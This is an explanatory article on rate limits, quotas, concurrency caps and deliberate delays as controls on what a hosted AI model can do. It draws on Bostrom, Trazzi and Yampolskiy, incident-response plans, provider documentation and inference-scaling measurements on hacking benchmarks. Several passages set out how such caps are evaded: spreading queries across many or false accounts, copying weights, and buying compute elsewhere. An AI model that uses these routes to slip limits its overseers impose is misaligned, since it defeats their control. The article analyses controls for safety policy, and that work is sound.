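# Rate limits and deliberate delays as controls on what a deployed AI model can do

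## What do rate limits and delays restrict in an AI model?

A rate limit caps how much a customer may use a service in a given period. Companies that serve AI models over the internet, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, set rate limits so that many customers can share a limited number of computers. They could also deliberately delay a model's answers. Neither measure changes the model itself, but AI safety researchers have proposed limiting speed and resources to restrict what an AI system can do in the world. Whether that works depends on how much people can still achieve with a limited model, and on whether anyone outside the company can confirm that the limit is in force.

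### How a hosted model answers a request

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units about as long as a short word or part of one. Its weights are numbers, set during training, that store what it has learned. To answer a request, a computer uses the weights to calculate one new token from the request's tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. A longer answer therefore takes more computation and more time. Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model, as opposed to the computation used to train it.

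Most people who use the strongest models never have access to the weights, which the company that runs the model (the provider) keeps on machines it owns or rents. A customer's program sends text to those machines through an application programming interface (API), along with a key that identifies the account. The provider's software checks the key, counts the tokens, puts the request in a queue for the chips and returns the answer. Since every request takes this route, the provider can count, refuse or delay requests. An open-weight model has public weights, so anyone with the hardware can run it without going through a provider.

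### Four quantities that a provider can cap

A rate limit caps requests or tokens per minute, hour or day. A quota caps total use over a longer period, such as a month, in tokens, money or compute. A concurrency limit caps the number of requests in progress at once. A deliberate delay adds to each answer's latency, the time between sending a request and receiving the reply. Providers have standard algorithms for metering requests, but the effect of a cap depends mostly on how the user's task is structured.

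Suppose a firm wants to check a program of 1,200 files for errors, and the model needs one minute and 10,000 tokens for each file. Without rate limits, the firm can send 1,200 requests at once and have every answer after about a minute. If the firm also has to trace one error to its origin, the model reads a file, learns from it which file to open next, and continues through 50 files. The firm cannot send these requests together, because each one depends on the answer before it.

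| Cap | Checking 1,200 files separately | Tracing one error through 50 files |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 minute | 50 minutes |
| Rate limit of 200,000 tokens a minute | 1 hour | 50 minutes |
| Quota of 3 million tokens a month | 300 files, then a wait until next month | 50 minutes |
| Concurrency limit of 4 requests | 5 hours | 50 minutes |
| Delay of 9 minutes added to each answer | 10 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes |
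| Concurrency limit of 4 and delay of 9 minutes | 50 hours | 8 hours 20 minutes |

The figures follow from two rules. If each answer takes *L* minutes and the provider allows *C* requests at a time, the user gets at most *C*/*L* answers a minute, so *N* separate requests take about *N* × *L*/*C* minutes. A chain of *k* dependent requests takes *k* × *L* minutes, however large *C* is. A nine-minute delay makes both jobs take ten times as long, but it adds only nine minutes to the check of separate files, because the firm waits for all the answers at the same time. It adds seven and a half hours to the chain, which incurs the delay 50 times. The rate limit and the concurrency limit slow the separate checks but not the chain. A quota doesn't slow the firm's work until the tokens run out. The work then stops, so the firm has to choose which 300 files matter most.

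### Why the same weights can do less

Effective capability is a narrower term than capability in the ordinary sense, and more useful for studying limits. A model's effective capability, written *E*(*p*, *T*, *B*), is the set of tasks that a user can complete with it at a given success rate *p*, within a given time *T* and compute budget *B*. Lowering *T* or *B* can remove tasks from this set but cannot add any.

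If the firm must release its program in twelve hours, it can still finish the check under a rate limit that stretches the check to one hour. A limit of four simultaneous requests combined with a nine-minute delay rules the task out, because the check would take 50 hours. The model's weights are the same in both cases. A firm with a week to spare could finish the check under either restriction, so a delay makes a model less capable only relative to a deadline or a faster rival.

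The compute budget also affects the success rate. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of controls on the use of AI models, describes how users get more ability from a finished model by sampling many answers, letting it reason for longer or combining several runs. In a hypothetical example, not based on measurements, an ability that needs 10^26 arithmetic operations of training if the model answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 if the model uses more compute at inference. The example shows why a legal threshold based on training compute, such as the European Union's presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 operations, gives an incomplete account of what a model can do. If more inference compute adds ability, then withholding it should remove some, but the amount varies by task and has to be measured.

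A limit restricts a model only while it is in force, because it doesn't change the model's weights. An employee who changes a setting restores all of *E* at once, and a thief who copies the weights to other machines gets a model without the limit. This is the main difference between capping a model's use and trying to train a dangerous skill out of it. A cap is also practical because a provider can impose it within minutes, on selected accounts, and undo a mistake just as quickly.

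### Early proposals to limit speed and resources

Much of the vocabulary for this discussion comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. He distinguished three ways a machine might surpass people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is many smaller intellects working together, and a quality superintelligence does intellectual work that people cannot manage in practice at any speed. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter on these three forms, makes a comparison that fits the table above quite well. A person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times faster, whereas ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit faster than one.

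In these terms, deliberate delay reduces speed, while concurrency limits and quotas restrict the number of copies at work. None of them directly limits quality, since a slow answer can still contain an idea no person would have had. According to the same guide, Bostrom also held that each form of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others. A cleverly designed system on slow hardware might, given time, help to build a fast one.

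Later in the book, Bostrom considered limiting a system's resources as a means of control, which he called "stunting". John Danaher's summary of the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies gives slow hardware, reduced memory and restricted data as examples. Bostrom thought that a system stunted too much would be just another piece of dumb software, while one stunted too little could overcome its limits. *Superintelligence 13*, the reading-group guide to this part, adds that such methods seem to stall a powerful system without providing a way to use it fully, and that someone less careful may build an unrestrained one in the meantime. The guide also says this may be too pessimistic, since a restrained system could help people reach a more stable situation.

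Bostrom's dilemma is less severe for a hosted model than for the single machine he had in mind, because a provider can set different limits for different users, such as a high limit for a hospital and a low one for an unknown new account. But part of the difficulty remains. The same requests that help a program's owner find errors would also help someone who intends to break into it, and the provider cannot tell the two apart by counting tokens.

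*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposes numerical limits to keep an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do the full range of human intellectual work, at or below human level. It proposes capping the system's operations per second at the number a brain performs, for which it cites an upper estimate of 10^17. It calls more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe because the system could then keep an offline copy of Wikipedia.

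Trazzi and Yampolskiy also proposed something close to deliberate delay. They suggested an artificial waiting period for the machine similar to the time people need to process a complex image, which is up to 100 milliseconds. For decisions, they used Hick's law, a finding from psychology that the time a person takes to choose grows linearly with the entropy of the options, a measure of how uncertain the choice is. With *n* equally likely options, the entropy is log₂ *n*, so the time is *a* + *b* log₂ *n* for some constants *a* and *b*. A machine built to follow this rule would take longer to choose when the choice was more uncertain.

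Trazzi and Yampolskiy raised several objections to their own scheme. A cap on hardware does little if the system can buy computing power online. Counting operations is not enough either, because evolution did not necessarily make the brain efficient, and a better algorithm might achieve more than a person with fewer operations. A system could therefore run at human speed and still do work of superhuman quality. They concluded that hardware limits must be combined with software limits, and admitted that a system so heavily constrained might not be generally intelligent. Two years later, in *Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2020) reported that standardized data on human limits were not available, so a cap modelled on human performance lacks a firm basis.

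### Limits as a response to incidents

By 2023 the strongest models were commercial services, and proposals could start from controls that providers already had. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, drew up a plan for cases in which a company discovers, after release, that its model is dangerous. They borrowed the form of the plan from cybersecurity, with stages for preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery, and they sorted the available measures into five groups:

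- restrictions on particular users
- limits on the frequency of access
- restrictions on capabilities or features
- restrictions on kinds of use
- shutdown of the model

The second group contains caps on four things: the calls a model makes to outside software, the prompts users submit, the number of end users, and the number of applications other companies build on the model. The company may set these caps per hour or per day, for each user or for all users together. The list does not include a delay on each answer or a cap on simultaneous requests. O'Brien and colleagues expected frequency limits to reduce the scale of an incident, for instance by slowing the production of misinformation. They thought output filters were a better fit for dangerous biological or chemical designs, which seems right because a user may need only one answer.

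The paper uses an invented case to illustrate how a cap on prompts would affect capability. A company raises the number of prompts per hour that customers may send. Under the old cap, agents built on the model (programs that feed it one prompt after another in pursuit of a goal) ran out of prompts several minutes into each hour, so few people found them usable. With the higher cap the agents work, and start-ups sell them widely. Journalists then discover that a political group has used such agents to destabilize a small country, and other agents are found stealing trade secrets about computer chips. The company restores the old cap for everyone except safety-critical customers on a list prepared in advance, spends several months identifying the culprits and adding safeguards, and then raises the cap again.

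The model in this story stays the same throughout, but what people can do with it increases, decreases and increases again as a single setting changes. The story is weak evidence because it is invented and was written with 2023-type agents in mind. It is more useful for showing what the cap is for. The company learns of the harm from the press after the damage is done, so the cap gives it time to investigate but comes too late to prevent that damage. O'Brien and colleagues also say that their restrictions are largely unenforceable for open-source models, which anyone can run without the developer's servers.

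### Two tests for a cap

A limit on use counts as a limit on capability only if it restricts what users can achieve, which the number on an account page does not establish. The firm with 1,200 files and twelve hours to spare would not notice a rate limit of 200,000 tokens a minute. If its deadline were ten minutes, it could open ten accounts and finish in six minutes. The relevant measure is which tasks a determined user can still complete by any available route, including other accounts and other models.

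Someone other than the provider must also be able to check the limit. The provider sets the cap, keeps the logs and earns money on the tokens it sells, so its own assurance is weak evidence for a regulator or a rival company. Trazzi and Yampolskiy wanted to display how much computing power each task used, with logs that the machine could not erase, but they meant this for the system's own supervisors. O'Brien and colleagues pointed to companies that rent out computers as a possible outside source, since these companies bill by the chip-hour and could report how much compute each customer uses. Their bills would show an AI provider's total consumption but not how the provider divided it among its users, and a provider that owns its data centres receives no such bill.

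It is hard to pass both tests. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on the use of AI models, and found that fifteen already have a commercial technical basis, but only where the company running the model cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. Ansari rated no mechanism as adequate against a state-level operator with high capability. The ratings are largely one author's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five. The threats behind the ratings are concrete, though. Users can spread their queries over many false accounts, and operators can lie about which model they are running.

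## How do providers limit requests, tokens and compute?

The simplest way to limit requests is the fixed window. The provider counts each account's requests, refuses any over the limit, and resets the count to zero at regular times. With a limit of ten requests per ten minutes, this method can let twenty requests through in two minutes. Cloudflare's *Rate limiting*, the documentation for a service that passes requests from applications to AI models, gives an example in which the windows begin at 12:00 and 12:10. A customer who sends ten requests at 12:09 and ten more at 12:11 stays within the limit because each group falls in its own window.

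A sliding window closes this gap. Each time a request arrives, the software counts how many the account has sent in the last ten minutes. At 12:11 the count is already ten, so the software refuses the second group, and the customer has to wait until 12:19. But the software has to store the arrival time of every recent request, whereas a fixed window needs only one number per account.

### The token bucket

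According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the company uses a third method, the token bucket, which is common in computer networks. A token in this sense is a permission to send something, unrelated to a model's tokens of text, so "credit" is a clearer word. The bucket holds at most *b* credits and refills at a steady rate of *r* credits a minute until it is full. A request uses one credit, or one credit for each token of text if the provider meters text. If the bucket holds too few credits, the request does not pass.

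In any period of length *T*, at most *b* + *rT* units can pass, because the bucket starts with at most *b* credits, gains at most *rT* during the period, and loses one for every unit that passes. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a networking textbook, proves this bound and gives the example of a bucket that holds four credits and gains one every three milliseconds. A sender can transmit four packets at once every 12 milliseconds, which is how long the bucket takes to refill. If the sender transmits one packet every millisecond instead, the first five pass and the sixth fails. This matches the bound, since 4 + 5/3 is about 5.7 and so only five whole packets can pass in the first five milliseconds.

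The capacity *b* therefore limits the size of a burst, and the refill rate *r* limits the total over a long period. Anthropic warns that it might enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second, which amounts to a very small bucket. A bucket stops filling once it is full, so a customer who stays idle for a week cannot save up that week's requests and send them all at once.

### Fifty requests a minute over a whole day

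Ansari recorded a limit of 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute for Anthropic's lowest tier of customers. That allows up to 72,000 requests a day, and a bucket with room for 50 credits raises the maximum by less than 0.1 per cent, to 72,050. Someone who read one answer a minute without sleeping would need 50 days to read one day's output. The limit would cause trouble for an application with a sudden surge of users, but it is loose for anyone who can spread the work over a day.

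The token limit is often tighter than the request limit. The firm with 1,200 files could send all of them in 24 minutes at 50 requests a minute. But if nearly all of the 10,000 tokens per file are input, the limit of 30,000 tokens allows only three files a minute, and the check takes 6 hours 40 minutes. The firm would still meet a twelve-hour deadline.

### What happens after a refusal

When a request exceeds the limit, the provider can hold it until the bucket refills, which network engineers call "shaping", or reject it, which they call "policing". Providers of AI models mostly reject requests, using a standard reply with the code 429, "too many requests". Nottingham and Fielding (2012) defined this reply for web servers in general in *Additional HTTP Status Codes*. It may include a field called Retry-After that gives the number of seconds to wait. They let each server decide how to identify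 users and count requests, so two providers can send the same reply under quite different rules.

Customers' software usually handles the refusal automatically. OpenAI's *Rate limits* recommends waiting at least as long as Retry-After specifies. If that field is missing, the software should wait briefly, lengthen the wait after each failure and add a small random delay so that programs do not all retry at once. Failed requests also count towards OpenAI's per-minute limit, so repeatedly resending a request prolongs the problem.

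Some 429 errors will not clear after a few seconds' wait. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* lists an exhausted prepaid balance and a monthly spending limit among the possible causes. When a customer reaches Anthropic's monthly spending cap, the error gives the date when access returns instead of a retry time.

OpenAI also refuses requests from customers whose traffic grows too fast, even if they are within their per-minute limits. As a rule of thumb, a customer who has reached one million input tokens a minute should increase traffic by no more than 50 per cent every 15 minutes. At that pace, growing to 40 million tokens a minute takes ten increases, or about two and a half hours. This is one of the few published limits that would slow a sudden surge by a customer with a very high allowance.

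A customer who can wait loses little from refusals. *Cap-and-Track* (Novotny, Szeto and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta analyses posts and live video by sending requests to outside providers and to its own machines. The system keeps each refused request in a queue and tries it again later. Every 15 seconds it raises its sending rate by 3 per cent if refusals make up at most 2 per cent of attempts, and lowers the rate if they make up more. After one provider updated its admission checks, Meta used on average 95.8 per cent of the capacity it had reserved with that provider. During one large job, the whole system handled 1.1 billion requests in 24 hours. Less urgent work waited longer, but no person was waiting for an answer.

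### What providers count

Requests are easy to count but are a poor measure of how much computation a customer uses, because one request may ask for a single word and another for a long report. Providers therefore count tokens as well. Anthropic sets separate limits for input and output tokens and does not count most cached input, which it has already processed. OpenAI also limits images and, for some models, minutes of audio. Google counts requests per minute, input tokens per minute and requests per day.

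Output is harder to limit than input, since nobody knows how long an answer will be until the model has finished it. OpenAI counts each request against the limit in advance, using either the maximum answer length the customer has set or an estimate based on the number of characters in the request, whichever is larger. Anthropic counts output tokens as the model produces them and ignores the maximum. One of Meta's own systems counts tokens only after the answer is complete. Novotny and colleagues found that this approach lets the system accept more work than its limit allows before it starts refusing requests.

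The maximum answer length also limits the compute that a single request can use. At OpenAI it includes reasoning tokens, the text a model produces while working through a problem before answering. Customers can adjust the amount of reasoning with a separate effort setting. OpenAI's sample code turns reasoning off and allows 64 tokens of output. At 50 requests a minute, a 64-token limit would allow at most 3,200 tokens of output a minute, whereas answers of 64,000 tokens each would produce 3.2 million, so a cap on requests alone is a poor way to limit compute. Customers can also put several tasks into one request, which OpenAI has recommended to those who reach their request limit before their token limit.

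In most cases the customer chooses the answer length and the effort, but a provider could fix both for an account or a model.

Spending is a better proxy for compute where prices rise with the size of the model and the length of the text. Google limits spending over any ten-minute period and also caps the total bill. Subscriptions to chat and coding applications often use longer periods, such as one allowance that renews every five hours and another for the week. A week contains about 33 five-hour periods. A weekly allowance worth ten of them would not affect someone who works hard for an afternoon, but after about two days it would stop someone who runs the model day and night.

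All of these limits apply to an organization or a project. At Google, for example, creating a second API key for the same project does not raise the limits.

### Published limits in 2026

Most of Ansari's figures for Anthropic are out of date. On 25 November 2026, Anthropic's lowest published tier, Start, allowed 1,000 to 4,000 requests a minute, depending on the model, and at least 500,000 input tokens. The top published tier, Scale, allowed 10,000 to 13,000 requests, compared with the 4,000 that Ansari gave for the fourth tier. Only the highest input limit, 10 million tokens a minute, is the same. The limits probably changed in the summer. On 26 June, Anthropic's help page *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* still described tiers numbered up to four, and by 30 July Anthropic had replaced them with Start, Build and Scale. Ansari's paper is dated September, so Ansari probably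 relied on an older copy of the documentation.

Some customers may still face a limit of about 50 requests a minute. Anthropic's new organizations can start in an Evaluation tier, which has lower limits that the company does not publish. In August 2026, Cloudflare limited requests for certain large open-weight models, including Kimi K2.6, to 50 a minute for customers who paid in advance and 20 for those on standard billing.

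The table gives Anthropic's limits for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's limits for GPT-6 Astra, both from November 2026, and Google's limits from July 2026. Anthropic's three tables of limits have no tier names, so matching them to the tiers assumes they are in tier order.

| Provider and tier | How to qualify | Requests a minute | Tokens a minute | Spending cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Start | Usage history and account standing | 4,000 | 2 million input, 400,000 output | $500 a month |
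| Anthropic, Build | Usage history and account standing | 10,000 | 5 million input, 1 million output | $1,000 a month |
| Anthropic, Scale | Usage history and account standing | 13,000 | 10 million input, 2 million output | $200,000 a month |
| OpenAI, Build | $5 in purchases | 5,000 | 1 million | $500 a month |
| OpenAI, Launch | $100 in purchases | 10,000 | 4 million | $5,000 a month |
| OpenAI, Grow | $500 in purchases | 15,000 | 40 million | $200,000 a month |
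| Google, Tier 1 | Active billing account | In the customer's dashboard | In the customer's dashboard | $250 |
| Google, Tier 2 | $100 paid, and 3 days since first payment | In the customer's dashboard | In the customer's dashboard | $2,000 |
| Google, Tier 3 | $1,000 paid, and 30 days since first payment | In the customer's dashboard | In the customer's dashboard | $20,000 to over $100,000 |

The monthly spending caps reverse the conclusion of the 50-request example. Over a month they allow much less use than the rate limits do, so they are usually the tighter limit on long jobs. Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that output costs $10 per million tokens and input costs nothing. A customer in Anthropic's Start tier could then buy 50 million output tokens a month, which would last 125 minutes at the full rate of 400,000 a minute. That is about 0.3 per cent of what the rate limit allows over 30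 days. Even in the Scale tier, a customer producing output at full speed would reach the $200,000 cap in about a week.

Getting a higher cap is not difficult. OpenAI moves customers up automatically as their total purchases grow, and $500 is enough for the tier that allows $200,000 of use a month. In late September 2026, that limit required $1,000. Google also makes customers wait up to 30 days after their first payment, which would hinder someone who wants a large allowance at short notice. Anthropic considers usage history and account standing, and customers can ask for an increase. None of these conditions requires customers to explain what they will use the model for, although Google may refuse an upgrade for other reasons after a review.

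Google shows the limits per minute only in each customer's account. In September 2026, Pasaribu asked on Google's developer forum for the exact daily limits of the three paid tiers, and the reply referred him to his dashboard (*Clarification on Gemini API Requests Per Day (RPD) Limits*). An outsider can therefore track the limits Anthropic and OpenAI promise from month to month, but would need a customer's help to track Google's.

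### Batch, priority and reserved capacity

Providers set separate limits for batches, in which a customer submits many requests at once and collects the answers later. Anthropic accepts up to 100,000 requests in one batch, which would take 33 hours to send at a limit of 50 a minute. It also limits each organization to between 200,000 and 500,000 waiting batch requests, depending on its tier. OpenAI and Google instead limit the number of tokens in the queue. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's limit rises from 5 million tokens in Tier 1 to 500 million in Tier 2, which a customer can reach by paying $100 and waiting three days.

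Other arrangements help customers who cannot wait. Google has a priority service with a default limit of 0.3 times the standard one, and these requests also count towards the customer's overall limit. Anthropic and OpenAI offer faster modes for some models, with separate limits. The companies thus already vary speed by customer and by model, but they do so to offer faster answers rather than to impose deliberate delays.

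Large customers can also reserve capacity, which OpenAI suggests to businesses whose traffic often grows faster than its rules allow. Novotny and colleagues, writing from Meta's side, explain that a reservation is a fixed allocation of tokens, whereas an ordinary quota sets a maximum without setting aside any hardware. When other customers keep the provider busy, Meta gets less than its quota, and the provider refuses the rest with the same 429 code. Anthropic and Google also say that their limits are not guaranteed amounts. A refusal therefore does not prove that the customer has reached a fixed limit, which makes limits harder to test from outside. OpenAI makes testing somewhat easier by using a different code, 503, when a model is overloaded.

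### Why providers set limits

The most common reason for limits is capacity. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all want to share their computers fairly among customers, and OpenAI and Google add that limits keep the service running well. Limits also help control costs, since a faulty program can run up a large bill overnight. Anthropic mentions accidental overspending, and Google says its ten-minute spending limit protects customers from unexpected charges.

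All three companies also mention abuse or misuse, though the words cover several problems, all of which depend on volume. OpenAI's example is a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods the service with requests to overload it. Anthropic links its low limits for new organizations to preventing fraud and abuse. To protect against large-scale automated misuse, OpenAI also advises developers who build on its models to set a daily, weekly or monthly limit for each of their users, with a hard cap or a manual review for those who exceed it.

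None of the three companies gives capping a dangerous ability as a reason for a limit in its rate-limit documentation. Ansari describes rate limiting as "the operational mechanism of capability throttling", but says it is currently used for billing, preventing abuse and allocating capacity. A company could still set a limit to cap a dangerous ability privately, since Anthropic arranges some customers' limits individually and does not publish them.

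The sizes of the limits are not evidence of a hidden safety purpose either. Anthropic's Claude Fable models have a quarter of the token allowance of Claude Opus 5.5 in the Start tier. Anthropic gives no reason, and scarce computing capacity or caution would explain the difference equally well. OpenAI gives Astra, its flagship, the same limits as two other models, Sol and Terra. It also controls access to models separately from rate limits, so a customer who qualifies for a high tier may still be unable to use a particular model. Refusing access is a more direct control than a rate limit for a provider worried about what a model can do.

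Limits come closest to a safety measure when a provider lowers them for a particular customer. According to Ansari, Anthropic's usage policy provides for throttling an account, then suspending it, then terminating its access, and the company's Safeguards Team decides when to take each step. Throttling gives the team a milder response than cutting off a customer who may be innocent. But as in the hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, throttling comes only after someone has noticed the misuse.

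## How much ability does a smaller compute budget remove?

Throttling an account leaves the user with fewer tokens to spend on each task. Researchers can study the effect by plotting the share of tasks solved against the token budget. They give a model a very large budget, record how many tokens it had used when it solved each task, and count how many tasks it would have solved under any smaller budget. The curve shows how effective capability *E*(*p*, *T*, *B*) shrinks as the compute budget *B* falls while the time *T* stays ample.

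The method may overstate the loss, because a model that knows its tokens are scarce might use them more efficiently. A small experiment in *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) found no clear sign of this. Showing an agent how many tokens it had used and how many remained did not significantly change its success rate on two tasks (12 of 16 runs succeeded with the counts shown, and 14 of 24 without them).

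### Seven benchmarks with large budgets

The broadest measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026) reports results for twelve models from OpenAI and Anthropic on seven benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The main experiment used six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. Each ran in the same simple agent program on five benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. The other two benchmarks test hacking skills, and their results come from earlier AISI data, with ten models on one and five on the other.

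Each model made ten attempts at every task in the main experiment. In five attempts, the software reported whether each answer was right, and in the other five it only confirmed that it had saved the answer. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. When its working text passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the older part with a summary so that the model could continue. The budgets covered input, output and reasoning tokens combined.

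The table compares the largest budget that other evaluators usually allow with the budget in this experiment. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget, which makes the benchmarks easier to compare.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget | Tested budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 12 |
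| TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores change little in the fifth column only because the tested budget was barely a third larger than the usual one. All six models were still improving at that limit. The nine-point figure is rough because it extrapolates from this small difference in budget and because McFadyen and colleagues had to estimate the usual budget from a time limit. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within 16,000 tokens, so a provider could withhold more than 99 per cent of the tested budget with little effect on the score.

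Performance can level off at large token budgets and still rise steeply at smaller ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of this research, reports a gain of about 25 per cent on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. A cap of 16 million tokens would hardly affect scores on SWE-Bench Pro, but a cap of 1 million would lower them a good deal.

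Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about caps. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple agent program. Better software might use a large budget more productively and so lose more under a cap. The researchers also gave credit if any answer in an attempt was right. A user who cannot recognize the right answer would gain less from a large budget, and scoring only the first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks.

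### Cyber tasks

On the two hacking benchmarks, which matter most for safety, most models were still improving when they reached the token limit. One benchmark is a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to break into a prepared system and find a hidden piece of text. All ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. The other, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. Three of the five models were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score and Claude Mythos Preview at a high one.

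AISI had first reported the pattern in March 2026 with Irregular, a company that also tests models on security tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. For about 8 per cent of the tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI cautions that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely. It adds that results from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, suggest the pattern may not hold for all software engineering.

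### What a logarithmic curve implies

If every doubling of the compute budget adds the same number of points to the success rate, the rate rises linearly with the logarithm of the budget. Cutting the budget from *B*₀ to *B* then lowers the success rate by *s* × log₁₀(*B*₀/*B*), where *s* is the number of points lost for each tenfold cut.

AISI gives a hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. These figures give *s* ≈ 18, so a tenfold cut from 50 million tokens to 5 million lowers the success rate by 18 percentage points, to 12 per cent. Halving the 50 million lowers it by only about 5 points, to 25 per cent, so a provider that withholds half the tokens removes little of the model's ability.

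An 18-point loss is proportionally larger when the starting success rate is lower. The model at 30 per cent would lose more than half of its successes. A model at 90 per cent would still succeed 72 per cent of the time after the same tenfold cut, if its curve had the same slope. A cap is therefore most effective against tasks that a model can only just do, and these tasks become easier with each new model.

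The smooth curve also obscures differences between individual tasks. A fixed token budget excludes the longest ones first. AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run on each of 289 software and cyber tasks with the time a skilled person would need. Successful runs needed thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task, and billions for a week's work. These figures are only orders of magnitude, because they rise faster than the power law AISI fitted to the data, which has an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

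The effect of a cap on a single task can therefore be more abrupt than gradual. In the power electronics experiment, agents limited to 115,000 output tokens passed two tasks in one of eight runs, and some used up the budget before writing anything. After the researchers doubled the limit, the agents passed all four runs. Four runs are too few for a reliable pass rate, but they illustrate how a change that shifts a whole benchmark score by a few points can determine whether agents pass a particular task.

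AISI also expressed the effect as a time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For current frontier models, the horizon on the cyber tasks is roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Cutting the token budget by a factor of twenty therefore shortens the horizon by a factor of about seven. The 14-hour figure is less certain because the longest task in the set takes only 12 hours.

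### When quality has no upper limit

Some tasks, such as making a program run faster, have better and worse solutions but no correct one. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) tested four agent systems on fourteen such problems, with five sessions of up to 100 million tokens on each problem. They compared the best solutions found at different budgets and converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of having the better solution.

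The study's baseline was to make separate attempts and keep the best one, which gains 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in tokens. Several agents improved faster than this at small budgets, but by the largest budgets all four improved more slowly in the combined results.

Elo ratings record how often one solution beats another, but not by how much. At the yardstick rate, an agent with half its rival's budget would find the better solution one time in three, and an agent with a tenth of the budget one time in eleven. The agent with the smaller budget would usually lose, even if its solutions were nearly as good. A cap that hardly affects someone working alone could therefore put a firm at a serious disadvantage in a contest where only the best entry wins.

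### Attackers and defenders under the same cap

A limit on cyber use would be easier to justify if it slowed attackers more than defenders. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (July 2026) tested models on both attack and defence and measured the budget in dollars. For attack they used Cybench, a set of 39 hacking challenges, with three runs at each. For defence they used BOTS v1, in which the model searches a fictional company's records to answer 31 questions about two break-ins. Most runs had a cap of $2.10 per challenge or question. After the runs had finished, they also counted any that had cost more than $0.80 as failures.

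| Model | Attack: score at $0.80 and at full budget | Change in points (95% interval) | Defence: score at $0.80 and at full budget | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6%, 74.4% | 18.8 (10.3 to 29.1) | 91.3%, 93.9% | 2.6 (0.0 to 7.1) |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1%, 86.3% | 10.3 (4.3 to 17.1) | 73.0%, 73.0% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5%, 94.0% | 2.6 (0.0 to 6.0) | 74.1%, 81.0% | 6.9 (1.6 to 13.6) |

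DeepSeek v4 Flash also ran the defensive questions with a $4.20 cap. It scored 0.9 points higher than with the $2.10 cap (interval −4.9 to +6.9), so the extra money had no clear effect. Kassianik and colleagues explain the difference between attacks and investigations by how the model spends the extra money. In an attack, it explores more and recovers from false starts, while in an investigation it often runs more searches after it has already missed the important record.

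The results only weakly support the idea that a cap would favour defenders. The lower budget hurt attack more than defence for Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek v4 Flash, but for GPT-5.5 the estimated loss was larger on defence. The defensive scores are also hard to interpret because the questions have been public for years. Without any access to the records, GPT-5.5 earned 54.9 per cent of the points and Claude Opus 4.8 earned 50 per cent. This suggests that the models had seen some answers in training, and a smaller budget would not remove answers they remember.

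Refusals changed the attack scores much more than the budget did. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 9.4 per cent of the hacking challenges in one run, because it refused most of them, and 87.2 per cent in a later run, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account. Other things may have changed between the two runs, but none of the budget cuts in the table lowered a score by anywhere near 78 points.

### Which tasks a quota would stop

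Providers limit accounts rather than tasks, so the table converts the measured token use per task into tasks per day under three limits. Two are the lowest and highest monthly spending caps that Anthropic publishes, $500 and $200,000. The third is a daily limit of 5 million tokens that Anthropic once set for Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, in one of its tiers. To convert the spending caps into tokens, the table assumes a price of $1 per million tokens of all kinds. This price is illustrative but of the right order of magnitude, since AISI's cyber runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

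| Task | Tokens | 5 million tokens a day | $500 a month | $200,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
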